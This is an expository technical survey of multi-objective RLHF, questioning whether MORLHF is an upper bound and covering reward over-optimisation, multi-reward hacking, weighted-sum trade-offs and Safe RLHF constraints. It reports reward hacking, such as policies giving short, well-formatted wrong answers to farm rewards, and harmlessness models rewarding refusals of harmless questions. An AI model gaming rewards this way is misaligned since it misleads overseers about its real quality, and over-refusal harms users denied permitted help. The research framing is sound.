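In October 2026, Lee and colleagues called MORLHF "the per-preference oracle in ideal settings", where a "preference" is a choice of objective weights. The words "in ideal settings" matter because their conditioned policy matched or exceeded MORLHF. Li, Du and colleagues make the strongest claim, describing their method as approaching "the theoretical upper bound defined by MORLHF". They don't prove that MORLHF is an upper bound, and they report elsewhere in the paper that training on a weighted sum can drift to the ends of the front or collapse.

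Other papers treat MORLHF as a baseline without calling it an oracle. Zhou and colleagues list it under "Baselines" with several other methods, and *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) includes it with fixed weights.

### Other things that the word can suggest

*Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) shows what it takes to prove an upper bound. Its algorithm, for general multi-objective reinforcement learning, relies on a subroutine called a Pareto oracle. Given a minimum score for each objective, the oracle either returns a policy that beats all the minimums, and that no other policy beats on every objective, or reports that it found none. The algorithm can use either result to rule out part of the space of possible scores.

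In the earlier example, suppose that models A (1, 5) and C (5, 1) each have the best possible score on one objective. No policy can then score above (5, 5). That limit is 4 points above A on helpfulness and 4 above C on harmlessness, so the first bound on what the search might still be missing is 4. If the oracle then finds B (3, 4), no policy can beat B on both objectives, and the remaining limits are (3, 5) and (5, 4). Each is within 2 points of B on both objectives. A theorem proved by Röpke and colleagues then implies that every Pareto-optimal policy is within 2 points of a known one on each objective.

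MORLHF has no equivalent to an oracle's report that no better solution exists, because PPO can fail to find a better language model even when there is one. Solvers that use neural networks can also miss solutions in Röpke and colleagues' method, so their algorithm backtracks whenever a new result contradicts an earlier answer.

MORLHF produces only an empirical Pareto front. Zhou and colleagues describe the ideal front as the best policies for the true reward functions, which they assume underlie people's judgements. The empirical front can differ from the ideal one because the reward models are wrong or the training fell short.

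A **preference oracle** supplies training labels. In *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), the policy writes two responses and the oracle compares them. The oracle can be wrong, and the paper allows for a range of oracles around the one used in training. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (2026) uses another language model, Kimi-K3, in place of human judges. Each call counts as one query, and every method gets the same number of queries. A preference oracle helps train the methods being compared, whereas MORLHF is one of those methods.

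Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest weighted reward. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of 64 draws averages about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, without any change to the model. In one question-answering experiment, Zhou and colleagues used the same reward models to pick the responses and grade them. They called this "an unfair oracle" and left it out of the main comparison. In their safety experiment with simulated feedback, they graded with separate reward models, so they kept best-of-n in, with n at 64 or 128.

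MORLHF has a milder form of the same advantage when the reward models used to train it also grade its test responses. But it receives their scores only on training prompts and must answer the test prompts without them.

### The argument in four premises

The case for treating MORLHF as the best that any method could do rests on four premises:

1. The reward models measure what people want from the assistant.
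2. The right trade-off is a fixed weighted sum of their scores.
3. Every undominated trade-off maximises some weighted sum.
4. Each training run reaches the maximum for its weights.

If all four hold, then no method that uses the same rewards can do better.

The argument depends mainly on premise 4. If a run has reached the highest weighted sum available, no rival can score higher on that sum, by definition. Premise 3 extends this from one weighting to the whole front, since MORLHF could also have reached any undominated trade-off that a rival finds, given suitable weights. Premises 1 and 2 connect the scores to people. Without premise 1, a higher score may not mean a better answer, and without premise 2, the highest weighted sum may not be the balance that a user wants.

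All four are open to doubt:

- **Premise 1:** Lee and colleagues found that one widely used harmlessness model rewards refusals to harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt.
- **Premise 2:** *Preference Orchestrator* argues that the right weights vary from prompt to prompt, and *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats the weighted sum as just one member of a family of ways to combine rewards.
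- **Premise 3:** Röpke and colleagues note that it can fail when policies must be deterministic, because the front may then have dents.
- **Premise 4:** Cheaper methods have sometimes beaten MORLHF at its own weightings.

The KL penalty adds another condition to this conclusion, because a perfect MORLHF run is unbeatable only among policies that stay at least as close to the reference policy. Papers usually plot only the rewards, so a policy further from the reference could beat the MORLHF run on the plot, as the policy that always gives the guarded answer did in the earlier example.

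Lee and colleagues count the penalty's effect as a separate source of error, shared by all methods that use the same β, rewards and reference policy. Zhou and colleagues account for it by comparing MORLHF with their own method on both KL divergence and reward, since a slightly higher reward may not justify moving much further from the reference policy.

### What each claim requires

Papers can make several different claims for MORLHF, and few of them need all four premises.

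| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| MORLHF is a useful reference point | A competent run with the same rewards, starting model and care in tuning as its rivals |
| No method gets a higher weighted score at these weights | Premise 4 |
| No method has a better front | Premises 3 and 4, and a fine grid of weightings |
| No method serves a user with these weights better | Premises 1, 2 and 4 |
| No method offers people a better choice of trade-offs | All four premises |

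In the rows about upper bounds, "better" at a given weighting means better at the same distance from the reference policy, or better after subtracting the KL penalty.

The grid matters in the third row because hypervolume tends to be higher when the points cover more of the front. In the question-answering experiments of Xie and colleagues, the MORLHF fronts had only two or three points, and the rewarded soups fronts had ten or eleven. MORLHF had the lower hypervolume on all three trade-offs, but that could happen even if each of its models were the best possible at its own weights. Testing the per-weighting oracle therefore requires comparing methods one weighting at a time.

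A dedicated model doesn't have to be optimal to serve as a practical reference point, because its score is known to be achievable. Suppose it gets a weighted score of 1.2, and a method that needs less compute gets 1.0 at the same weights. The second method is then at least 0.2 below the optimum, even if the dedicated run went badly. Lee and colleagues use MORLHF this way, taking the largest gap across the grid as a minimum estimate of how far their conditioned policy falls short.

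Matching the oracle's score doesn't show that a method is close to optimal. If the dedicated run and a method that uses less compute both score 1.2, both may be far below the highest achievable score. If the other method scores 1.3, the dedicated run fell at least 0.1 short of that highest score, perhaps because of poor training or the KL penalty. Matching the oracle therefore shows only that a method is as good as a particular set of training runs, and how impressive that is depends on how well those runs went.

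## Whether the reward models measure helpfulness and harmlessness

The first premise of the oracle argument is that the reward models measure what people want from an assistant. A reward model can predict annotators' choices well and still fail to measure this. It is trained on responses that earlier models wrote. RLHF then moves the policy towards new responses that score highly, and some of these score highly only because the reward model overrates them.

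### When the score rises and quality falls

Over-optimisation begins when further training still raises the proxy reward but lowers the quality that the reward is meant to measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges because human labels cost too much at the scale they needed. They used the gold model to label pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they trained policies against the proxies, mostly without a KL penalty, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

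The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For policies trained with PPO, this curve fitted the gold score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here $d$ measures the distance from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The gold score peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and the gain falls to zero at 2.7 times that distance. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$ and about the same $a$, so their gold scores peaked higher and at a greater distance. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion.

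In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty did not make the proxies more reliable. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping the run early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. If it also holds for MORLHF, a larger β would reduce overoptimization only in the way that stopping training earlier does.

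Random error in the reward model explains part of the gap between the two scores. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Picking responses with high proxy scores then partly picks lucky noise, and each point of proxy gain brings only this much true gain:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

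This fraction can differ between the two objectives. If noise makes up half the variance of the helpfulness score and a tenth of the variance of the harmlessness score, a one-point gain in score corresponds to a gain in true quality of 0.5 points for helpfulness and 0.9 points for harmlessness. A front plotted from the proxy scores would then show the wrong trade-off between the objectives. But this kind of noise never makes true quality fall, so the decline that Gao and colleagues saw must have another cause, such as errors that grow as responses become more unusual.

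Recent reward models have the same problem. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained proxy reward models to imitate an expert model's judgments. When the proxies learned only from the expert's numerical scores, over-optimisation began within 200 steps of reinforcement learning in every iteration. Proxies that also learned from the expert's written feedback were considerably more robust. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that aggressive optimisation against an imperfect proxy inevitably harms true quality once the policy has moved far enough.

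### What a second reward changes

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, ran what they believed was the first study of over-optimisation with a combined reward. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward was METEOR, which measures how closely the words match those of the real reply. The other, intent, was 1 if a classifier put the generated line in the same category as the real one, such as "question", and 0 otherwise. As their measure of true quality, they averaged six other automatic metrics, three for overlap with the real reply and three for variety.

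They first trained policies on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty. In both cases quality rose and then fell, and they called the reward score at which quality peaked the proxy point. They then fitted a surface that predicted quality from both scores together. It peaked at a different pair of scores from the two proxy points, so the score at which raising one reward stops improving quality depends on the score of the other.

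To test this, they trained policies to reach and hold scores of 0.23 on METEOR and 0.48 on intent. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse quality. Targets chosen by considering both rewards together also worked better than targets chosen for each reward separately.

For MORLHF, this suggests that a harmlessness reward model has no single score beyond which it becomes unreliable. The limit may shift with the objective weights. If it does, using one β and one training length for the whole grid would suit some weightings but lead to over-optimisation under others. Moskovitz and colleagues also point out that the best fixed weights depend on the length of the run. When they tuned the weights for 128,000 steps and then trained for three times as long, quality was less stable than with a constrained method that adjusts the weights during training.

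The experiment shows that this interaction can happen, but it gives little evidence of how large the effect is for an assistant. The researchers chose the six quality metrics to produce over-optimisation with both rewards, not to match human preferences, and neither reward came from human comparisons. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reused the constrained method with a learned reward model and a gold model, but with only one reward. None of these studies repeats Gao and colleagues' experiment with separate gold models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

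### Good rewards, bad total

Work from 2025 and 2026 has found a related failure that can occur even when every reward is accurate. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that GRPO tends to optimise the rewards that vary most and ignore the others. In machine translation, for example, GRPO raised readability but neglected consistency with the source text.

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers. Once these dominated, few groups of responses contained a correct one to learn from.

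Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model already good at mathematics, with equal reward weights cut its average accuracy on three test sets from 55.9% to 37.5%. The same method raised a weaker base model's accuracy from 8.5% to 15.9%, so adding up rewards doesn't always damage the main task.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) found a larger collapse. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and measured the share of problems it solved in at least one of four attempts. The share was 63.4% when they rewarded only correctness, but 22.0% when they added an equal reward for staying under 200 tokens, and the average response shrank to nine tokens. Short correct solutions existed, but giving only a guess was an easier way to earn the length reward.

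Another test rewarded negative final answers, which are right for only about 5% of the problems. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, every weight tried for this reward, from 0.1 to 0.5, eventually led to almost 100% negative answers. Accuracy ended at 2% to 3%, compared with 31% when training on correctness alone.

At a weight of 0.1, the policy did not maximise the weighted sum. Always giving a negative answer earns about 0.12 (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1), whereas the model trained on correctness alone would have earned about 0.28. Li and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's normalisation. When every response in a group is wrong, only the sign reward differs between them, so dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages whether the sign reward's weight is 0.1 or 0.5.

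These results count against the later premises of the oracle argument more than the first, because a program could check correctness exactly. They matter here because a rising total is weak evidence that each objective is improving, even when every reward is sound. An assistant might drift towards refusals in the same way, since Bai and colleagues found harmlessness easier to learn than helpfulness. But the evidence comes mainly from tasks with one clear main goal. Yuan and colleagues also tried open-ended alignment with learned reward models, whose scores were more closely correlated. Adjusting the weights during training helped less there than in mathematics.

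### When the training reward is also the grader

Papers on MORLHF often grade test responses with the reward models used to train the policy. This is a fair way to check whether training worked, or which method reaches the highest weighted score at given objective weights, because those reward models define the score. But it can't show that the reward models measure helpfulness and harmlessness. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) observes that optimising a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's own score, whatever happens to the true score.

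This kind of grading may also favour the oracle. A per-weighting run trains entirely on the sum that the graders compute, so it has more opportunity to exploit their errors than a method that optimises the sum less directly. A method that needs less compute could therefore fall below the MORLHF front on the plot and still produce answers that people prefer.

Some of the graders are also small or not very accurate. *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (Fu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) followed Yang and colleagues in grading HH-RLHF responses with ready-made reward models from Hugging Face. These agreed with the annotators' choice 73% of the time for helpfulness and 74% for harmlessness. For a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with about 30,000 comparisons, Fu and colleagues trained their own graders from GPT-2-large, a 2019 model with fewer than a billion parameters. Those graders agreed with the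 annotators 78% of the time for helpfulness and 74% for harmlessness.

Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. Part of the remaining error reflects disagreement among people, which was common in BeaverTails. But accuracy on existing pairs doesn't show how a reward model will behave once a policy is trained against it. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, but found only weak evidence for this.

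### What an independent judge adds

A judge that was not used in training can reveal gains that exist only on the training reward. Zhou and colleagues used such a judge, a GPT model, for some of their comparisons. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* shows how much the choice of judge can matter. It uses the Beaver scoring models and GPT-4o to compare several methods on Llama-3.2-3B, including rewarded soups, Safe RLHF (which maximises helpfulness under a limit on harm) and its own method, which adds "preference vectors" to the model's parameters. Higher is better in every column.

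| Method | Beaver: helpful | Beaver: harmless | GPT-4o: helpful | GPT-4o: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 0.46 | 4.76 | 5.55 | 8.65 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.94 | 5.04 | 5.36 | 7.48 |
| Preference vectors | 1.39 | 3.59 | 5.64 | 7.89 |

Safe RLHF dominates rewarded soups on the Beaver models' scores, but GPT-4o's scores reverse this order. Safe RLHF also drops from best to worst of the three methods on harmlessness. The front therefore depends on which set of scores is used.

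The table doesn't show which judge is right. GPT-4o has its own biases, and only human ratings could decide between the judges. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job and share weaknesses, including a reliance on spurious correlations. For example, if the training reward and the judge both give higher scores to long answers, training can raise the judge's scores without making the answers more helpful or harmless.

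Judges also vary in how independent they are. The Beaver models learned from the same dataset that the paper used for alignment, so they and the policies may both reflect its annotators' habits, even if the policies never trained against the Beaver models.

A judge may also measure something other than harmlessness. The paper's third judge, Perspective API, scores how toxic the wording is, so politely worded dangerous instructions could still get a low toxicity score. Its scores for all fifteen models compared were between 0.043 and 0.069, so they do little to distinguish the models.

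### How strongly the two scores conflict

Fu and colleagues also measured the conflict between the two objectives. They had Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, respond to prompts from both datasets. They then scored the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness and computed Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). The correlation was −0.51 on HH-RLHF and −0.61 on PKU-SafeRLHF, so more helpful responses tended to be less harmless, though there were many exceptions.

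These figures pool responses to different prompts, so they don't show that a model must give up one quality to gain the other. Suppose a request for a recipe gets two responses with helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (1, 3) and (2, 4), and a dangerous request gets two with scores of (4, 0) and (5, 1). For each prompt, the second response is better on both qualities, so they don't conflict, but the rank correlation across all four responses is −0.6.

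Bradley–Terry training makes such comparisons across prompts especially doubtful. Its loss compares only responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't determine how scores for different prompts compare. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* similarly warns that correlations between raw proxy and expert rewards across prompts may be biased, and it also measures their agreement within each prompt.

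The worse-than-chance accuracy that Bai and colleagues found is better evidence of a real conflict, because each choice was between two responses to the same prompt. But it too may partly reflect which prompts the crowdworkers wrote. A more direct test would use the separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF to count how often the more helpful of two responses is also the more harmful one.

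### Moving the front by rewriting the prompts

In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (May 2026), Huang, Lin and colleagues argued that much of the apparent trade-off comes from prompts that exercise only one reward. They sampled 16, 32 and 64 responses to each safety prompt and helpfulness prompt. On the safety prompts, more than 30% of responses got the lowest of five helpfulness scores, and drawing more samples didn't raise the highest score. They concluded that the prompts limited the scores.

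Part of this limit comes from how they defined helpfulness. They told the judge not to mark a response down for being illegal or dangerous, so a refusal scores badly even when refusing is appropriate.

Their method, MORA, changes the prompts:

1. Find safety prompts on which the model's average helpfulness is below 3.5 out of 5.
2. Have a language model merge each one with an unrelated ordinary request into a single natural-sounding message, in four versions.
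3. Sample eight responses to each version, and discard versions whose responses are all safe or all unsafe.
4. Keep the version with the largest gap in reward between its best safe response and its worst unsafe one.
5. Train the model to prefer the first of those responses to the second.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues replaced the pure safety data with 5,856 of these merged examples. They measured harmlessness as the share of safe responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. They measured helpfulness as the win rate on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, with the untrained Llama 3 model at 50%.

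| Training method | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the mixed data | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| MO-ODPO, a conditioned policy | 95.0% | 69.1% |
| MORA | 96.5% | 79.1% |

MORA therefore beat both alternatives on both measures. The paper reports an average lead of 4.6 points over the strongest baseline, but that figure uses an average of 86.67 for MORA, whose two scores average 87.84. When models were trained on the objectives in sequence, with truthfulness included, MORA also had the highest average on both Llama 3 and Mistral, although ordinary DPO scored slightly higher on helpfulness in one of the four comparisons.

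The researchers used Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, both to sort responses into safe and unsafe when building the training pairs and to grade the answers to AdvBench. Some of the harmlessness gain may therefore be specific to that classifier's criteria for safety.

The merged prompts also pose a different problem from the original ones. If a message asks for both a recipe and a way to hurt someone, a model can answer the first request and refuse the second. Training on such prompts teaches the model to refuse selectively, which is useful, but it doesn't remove the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness when the whole request is dangerous. The tests can't reveal that conflict either, because they measure helpfulness on ordinary requests and harmlessness on harmful ones, so a model that always told the two apart could score close to the maximum on both.

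Huang and colleagues trained only with DPO and did not compare MORA with MORLHF, so it is unknown how far the merged prompts would move a MORLHF Pareto front. If the prompts did move it, the per-weighting oracle would be a limit only for methods trained on the same prompts, and a developer could exceed it by changing the data instead of the algorithm.

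## Whether a fixed weighted sum captures the right trade-off

MORLHF turns the choice between helpfulness and harmlessness into a choice of objective weights. This is enough only if a weighted sum captures what people want (premise 2) and every undominated trade-off maximises some weighted sum (premise 3). Premise 3 is a mathematical claim that mostly holds in theory. Premise 2 is more doubtful, because a model can have a high weighted sum and still behave in a way nobody would choose.

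### Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

Recall that no policy dominates one with the highest weighted sum at positive objective weights. In symbols, the weighted sums of such a policy $\pi$ and any other policy $\pi'$ differ by

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{J}(\pi')-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{J}(\pi)=\sum_i w_i\big(J_i(\pi')-J_i(\pi)\big)$$

A policy $\pi$ with the highest weighted sum is Pareto-optimal, because any policy $\pi'$ that dominated it would have a higher weighted sum. Lee and colleagues call such a policy "supported" Pareto-optimal.

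Real runs stop short of the maximum. If a run ends within $\varepsilon$ of it, the same equation shows that a dominating policy can be better on objective $i$ by at most $\varepsilon/w_i$, so the guarantee is weakest for the objective with the smallest weight. With a shortfall of 0.05 and a harmlessness weight of 0.1, another policy could score up to half a point higher on harmlessness without scoring lower on helpfulness.

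The converse asks whether every undominated policy maximises some weighted sum. It does if developers may mix policies freely. Take any two policies and flip a biased coin before each response to decide which one answers. If the first answers with probability $\alpha$, the average rewards are

$$\alpha\,\mathbf{J}(\pi_a)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{J}(\pi_b)$$

which lies on the straight line between the two original points. The set of attainable average rewards therefore contains the whole line between any two of its points, which is what it means for a set to be convex.

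Take an undominated point $\mathbf{v}$ in this set. The points that are better than $\mathbf{v}$ on every objective form another convex set, and none of them is attainable. A straight line (or a plane, with three objectives) can separate any two convex sets that don't overlap. Let $\mathbf{w}$ be the direction perpendicular to that line, pointing toward the better points. None of its entries can be negative, because the points better than $\mathbf{v}$ extend without limit on every objective. Scaled to sum to one, $\mathbf{w}$ is a valid set of objective weights, and no attainable point has a higher weighted sum than $\mathbf{v}$.

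Full coverage has two exceptions. If part of the front is straight, all the points on that part have the same weighted sum at one particular weighting, so a run at that weighting could end at any of them. Some points at the ends of the front may maximise the weighted sum only when one weight is zero, and a dominated policy can then tie with them.

A language model can in principle imitate a coin flip between two policies, since it already samples its words at random. It can open with an apology some of the time and with an answer the rest of the time. But a particular network may be unable to represent every mixture, especially if training changes only a small share of its parameters. Suppose its policies depend on one number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and give average scores of $\theta$ for helpfulness and $(1-\theta)^2$ for harmlessness. The Pareto front then runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0) and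 curves below the straight line between them, passing through (0.5, 0.25). Every weighted sum is highest at one of the two ends, so optimizing a fixed weighting never produces a policy between them.

Even then, the developer could choose between the two end models by coin flip and average (0.5, 0.5), which beats the policy in the dent. Dents matter mainly when the developer must serve a single network or responses must be deterministic. Determinism is less restrictive when there are many prompts, because a deterministic model can refuse some and answer others, with averages close to those of the coin flip.

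### The claim that fixed weights miss the front

Lu, Wang and colleagues argue in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) that fixed weights provably miss the non-convex parts of a Pareto front. They add that reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because the objectives are highly non-convex functions of the model's parameters.

The first claim is correct whenever a front has dents, but the second doesn't imply that it has any. The set of attainable scores can be convex even when the relation between parameters and scores is complicated, and it is convex if the network can represent mixtures. The complicated relation does cast doubt on premise 4, because a training run may get stuck before it reaches the highest weighted sum.

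Their experiments also bear more on premise 4. They trained Qwen3-8B on math problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They compared three fixed weightings with a method that adjusts the weights during training based on the objectives' gradients. The table shows averages over each run's undominated checkpoints for two training algorithms. REINFORCE is a simpler relative of PPO.

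| Algorithm and weighting | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, accuracy-focused | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| GRPO, balanced | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| GRPO, efficiency-focused | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| GRPO, shifting weights | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
| REINFORCE, accuracy-focused | 0.764 | 1,375 | 0.830 |
| REINFORCE, balanced | 0.760 | 1,336 | 0.850 |
| REINFORCE, efficiency-focused | 0.755 | 1,361 | 0.825 |
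| REINFORCE, shifting weights | 0.802 | 1,202 | 0.868 |

With both algorithms, the shifting weights did at least as well as every fixed weighting on all three measures, probably because they made training more efficient. Conciseness was quick to learn, and its weight soon fell to about 0.2, which left more of each update for accuracy. A dent in the front can't explain the result, because a policy in a dent is undominated but never dominates a policy that maximises a weighted sum, as the proof above shows. If one run dominates another on the trained rewards, the second run failed to maximise its own weighted sum.

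With RLOO, a third algorithm, shifting weights gave shorter and clearer answers than the efficiency-focused weighting but slightly lower accuracy (0.820 against 0.830).

Lu and colleagues also tested a method that keeps the developer's weights but multiplies the whole weighted reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the latest checkpoint has extended the front. This common factor leaves the balance between objectives unchanged, and under GRPO it should cancel out because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The differences they report for this method under GRPO may therefore be ordinary variation between runs. For example, accuracy rose from 0.832 to 0.850 at one weighting and fell from 0.832 to 0.825 at another.

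Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict more sharply on a dangerous request than any of the mathematics objectives do with each other. The researchers note that shortening answers always reduced accuracy on two other models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and that their methods gained little on those models.

### What the KL penalty changes

MORLHF maximises the weighted sum minus a KL penalty, so the first proof needs an extra term. Write $K(\pi)$ for a policy's average KL divergence from the reference policy. If $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$ is the optimum, then for any other policy $\pi'$

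$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\big(\mathbf{J}(\pi')-\mathbf{J}(\pi_{\mathbf{w}})\big)\;\le\;\beta\,\big(K(\pi')-K(\pi_{\mathbf{w}})\big)$$

If $\pi'$ dominates the optimum on the rewards and all the weights are positive, the left side is positive. $\pi'$ must then be further from the reference than the optimum is, by at least the gain in weighted reward divided by β.

In the earlier example with a refusal, a guarded answer and an unguarded answer, the equal-weights policy had a KL divergence of 0.10 from the reference. The policy that always gave the guarded answer scored 0.40 higher on the weighted sum, but its divergence was 1.20.

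Under the penalty, a grid of runs with the same β also traces a front whose policies are at different distances from the reference policy. In that example, the divergences at helpfulness weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 were 0.55, 0.10 and 0.17. The policy at 0.1 moved furthest because the reference policy gave the unguarded answer half the time. A plot of rewards alone puts these three policies on one curve without showing how far each one moved.

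Weighted sums can still cover every optimal trade-off when training includes a KL penalty. Mixing two policies gives a KL divergence from the reference policy no higher than the weighted average of theirs, so the rewards attainable within any given divergence still form a convex set. The penalty also removes ties, because it makes the optimum unique. But to reach every optimal trade-off at a chosen divergence, a developer would have to adjust the penalty coefficient β along with the weights.

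### A lottery that looks better on paper

Convexity depends on counting a coin flip between two responses as a real alternative to a response in between. Suppose a model can answer a risky question in three ways:

- a refusal, with scores of −1 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness
- an unguarded answer, with scores of 2 and −2
- a middling answer, with scores of 0 and 0.4.

A model that refuses two times in three and otherwise answers unguardedly averages 0 for helpfulness and 0.67 for harmlessness, so it dominates a model that always gives the middling answer. Without a KL penalty, no weighting selects the middling answer. Refusing has the highest weighted sum when the helpfulness weight is below 4/7 (about 0.57), and the unguarded answer does when it is above 4/7. A grid of eleven weightings would produce six models that always refuse and five that always answer unguardedly.

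Few people would want a model that chooses at random between refusing and answering without safeguards. An honest user gets no answer two times in three. A malicious user can ask again, and has an 87% chance of getting at least one unguarded answer in five attempts. The average harmlessness score lets two refusals offset one dangerous answer, even though they don't undo its harm.

The wording of a request, rather than chance, can decide whether a model answers or refuses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse harmful requests. The model answered in full when asked in neutral language how to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused outright when asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious language. Such a model can look moderately helpful and moderately safe when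 its scores are averaged over the two requests.

Averaging can be defended on the grounds that total harm across millions of conversations is what matters. If the scores measured real benefit and damage, a model with a better average would do more good, so the problem would lie in the scores. Suppose the unguarded answer's harmlessness score should be −8. The lottery would then average −1.33 for harmlessness, well below the middling answer, which would have the highest weighted sum at any helpfulness weight between about 0.62 and 0.81.

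A fixed weighted sum can favour moderate answers if the harmlessness score falls steeply enough for severe harm. Bradley–Terry training does not ensure this, because it bases score gaps on how consistently annotators prefer one response to another, and they may reject a rude reply as consistently as instructions for making a weapon.

### Putting a limit on harm

Instead of choosing an exchange rate, a developer can set a limit on harm and maximise helpfulness within it. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, do this with a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$ for harm. Their stated aim is to

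$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(y,x)\le 0 \text{ for every prompt and response.}$$

The cost model learns which of two responses is more harmful. An ordinary Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero, so the model also learns to give positive costs to responses that annotators labelled unsafe and negative costs to those labelled safe. It classified 95.6% of test responses correctly in the first round, 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third.

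A limit on every possible response is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so Dai and colleagues replaced it with a limit on the average cost, $\mathbb{E}[C]+d\le 0$, where $d$ sets how strict the limit is. They then solve

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[-\mathbb{E}[R]+\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C]+d)\big]$$

by alternating two steps. One updates the policy with PPO on the reward minus λ times the cost. The other raises λ if the average cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below. The multiplier λ is therefore an objective weight that training sets automatically.

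If the limit applies to the average cost instead of to every response, a lottery can again be the best policy. In the three-answer example, with cost defined as the negative of harmlessness and $d = 0$, the original limit forbids the unguarded answer, and the middling answer is the more helpful of the two that remain. Under the average limit, the best policy is a coin flip between refusing and answering unguardedly, which averages 0.5 for helpfulness and exactly 0 for harmlessness.

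Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, collecting new human labels each round and adding red-team prompts from the second round on. The share of responses that crowdworkers marked as harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human judges also rated the final model as much more helpful. The new data surely contributed to these gains, so the limit doesn't account for all of the improvement.

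A more direct test compared Safe RLHF with training on a fixed combination, $R-\nu C$, with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. These values correspond to harmlessness weights from about 0.01 to 0.99. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of Alpaca-7B. When ν was 0.5 or lower, or 5 or higher, one objective improved at the other's expense. When ν was 1 or 2, both improved, but by less than with Safe RLHF.

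This counts against those seven runs more than against weighted sums in general, because the best multiplier may lie between two of the settings. The fixed combinations also differ in more than how they balance the two objectives. Dividing $R-\nu C$ by $1+\nu$ gives weights that sum to one, but it also divides the KL penalty by $1+\nu$. Unless the training code corrects for this, the run at 100 had an effective β about 50 times smaller than the run at 1. An adaptive multiplier may also make training work better, which would again concern premise 4.

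Safe RLHF also offers no formal guarantee that the finished model will stay within its limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points this out and proposes a version that guarantees it with a stated probability. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), another successor, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average. That comes closer to ruling out the lottery, because many refusals can no longer offset a few very harmful responses.

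Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, extends the idea to several objectives with a method called MOPO. One objective is primary, and each of the others gets a minimum:

$$\text{maximise } J_1(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_k(\pi)\ge b_k \text{ for } k=2,\dots,n$$

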